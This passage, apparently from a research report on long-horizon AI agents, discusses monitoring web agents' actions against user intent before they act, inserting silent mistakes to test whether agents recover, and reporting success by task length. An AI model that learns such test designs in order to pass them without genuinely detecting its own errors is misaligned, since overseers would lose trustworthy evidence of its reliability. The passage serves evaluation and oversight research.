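This measure is the least tested of those considered here. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* mentions InferAct, a method that checks each action against the user's intent before the agent takes it. But the audit by Rahman and colleagues only counted unsafe actions after they happened. In the November 2026 study, almost no run touched a shared or outside system, so its estimates of which safeguards would help are also inconclusive.

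### Inserting mistakes on purpose

When an agent rarely makes mistakes during testing, developers have few chances to see how it recovers, but they can insert mistakes themselves. In experiments, for example, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, and Nie and colleagues inserted a failed call. The method's value as a routine test before deployment is less clear, because these experiments didn't compare the results with how the same agents later performed in real use.

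The inserted mistakes should include some that produce no error message, since agents are much worse at noticing those. For example, a tester could change a figure in the agent's notes at step 20 while leaving the correct figure in the original file. The agent passes if it notices the conflict and corrects everything that depended on the wrong figure. Changing its next action isn't enough, because in many of the failed runs in the November study, the agent made a new plan but based it on the old mistake.

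Testers should insert the same mistake early and late in a run, and before and after a summary. If the agent recovers from it at step 20 but not at step 400, its ability to recover depends on the length of the run, even if it makes mistakes no more often at step 400 than earlier.

### Reporting reliability by length

Developers can also report success separately for each task length, along with the number of attempts and the greatest length they tested. Wang and colleagues and Mittal both did this and found a sharp decline that a single average would have hidden. Developers should group runs by the number of steps the task requires, not the number the agent took, because failures can make a run longer. Reporting success by the number of summaries would also show whether an agent gets worse with each one.

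Averages are particularly misleading for a model trained on chains, since its results may be excellent up to the longest chain it practised and poor beyond that. Qwen2.5-72B had no such training, as far as we know, but its results in Mittal's experiment follow the same pattern. Its average over the four lengths was 75%, and a user with a 16-step task could not tell from that figure that the model would fail about seven times out of eight.
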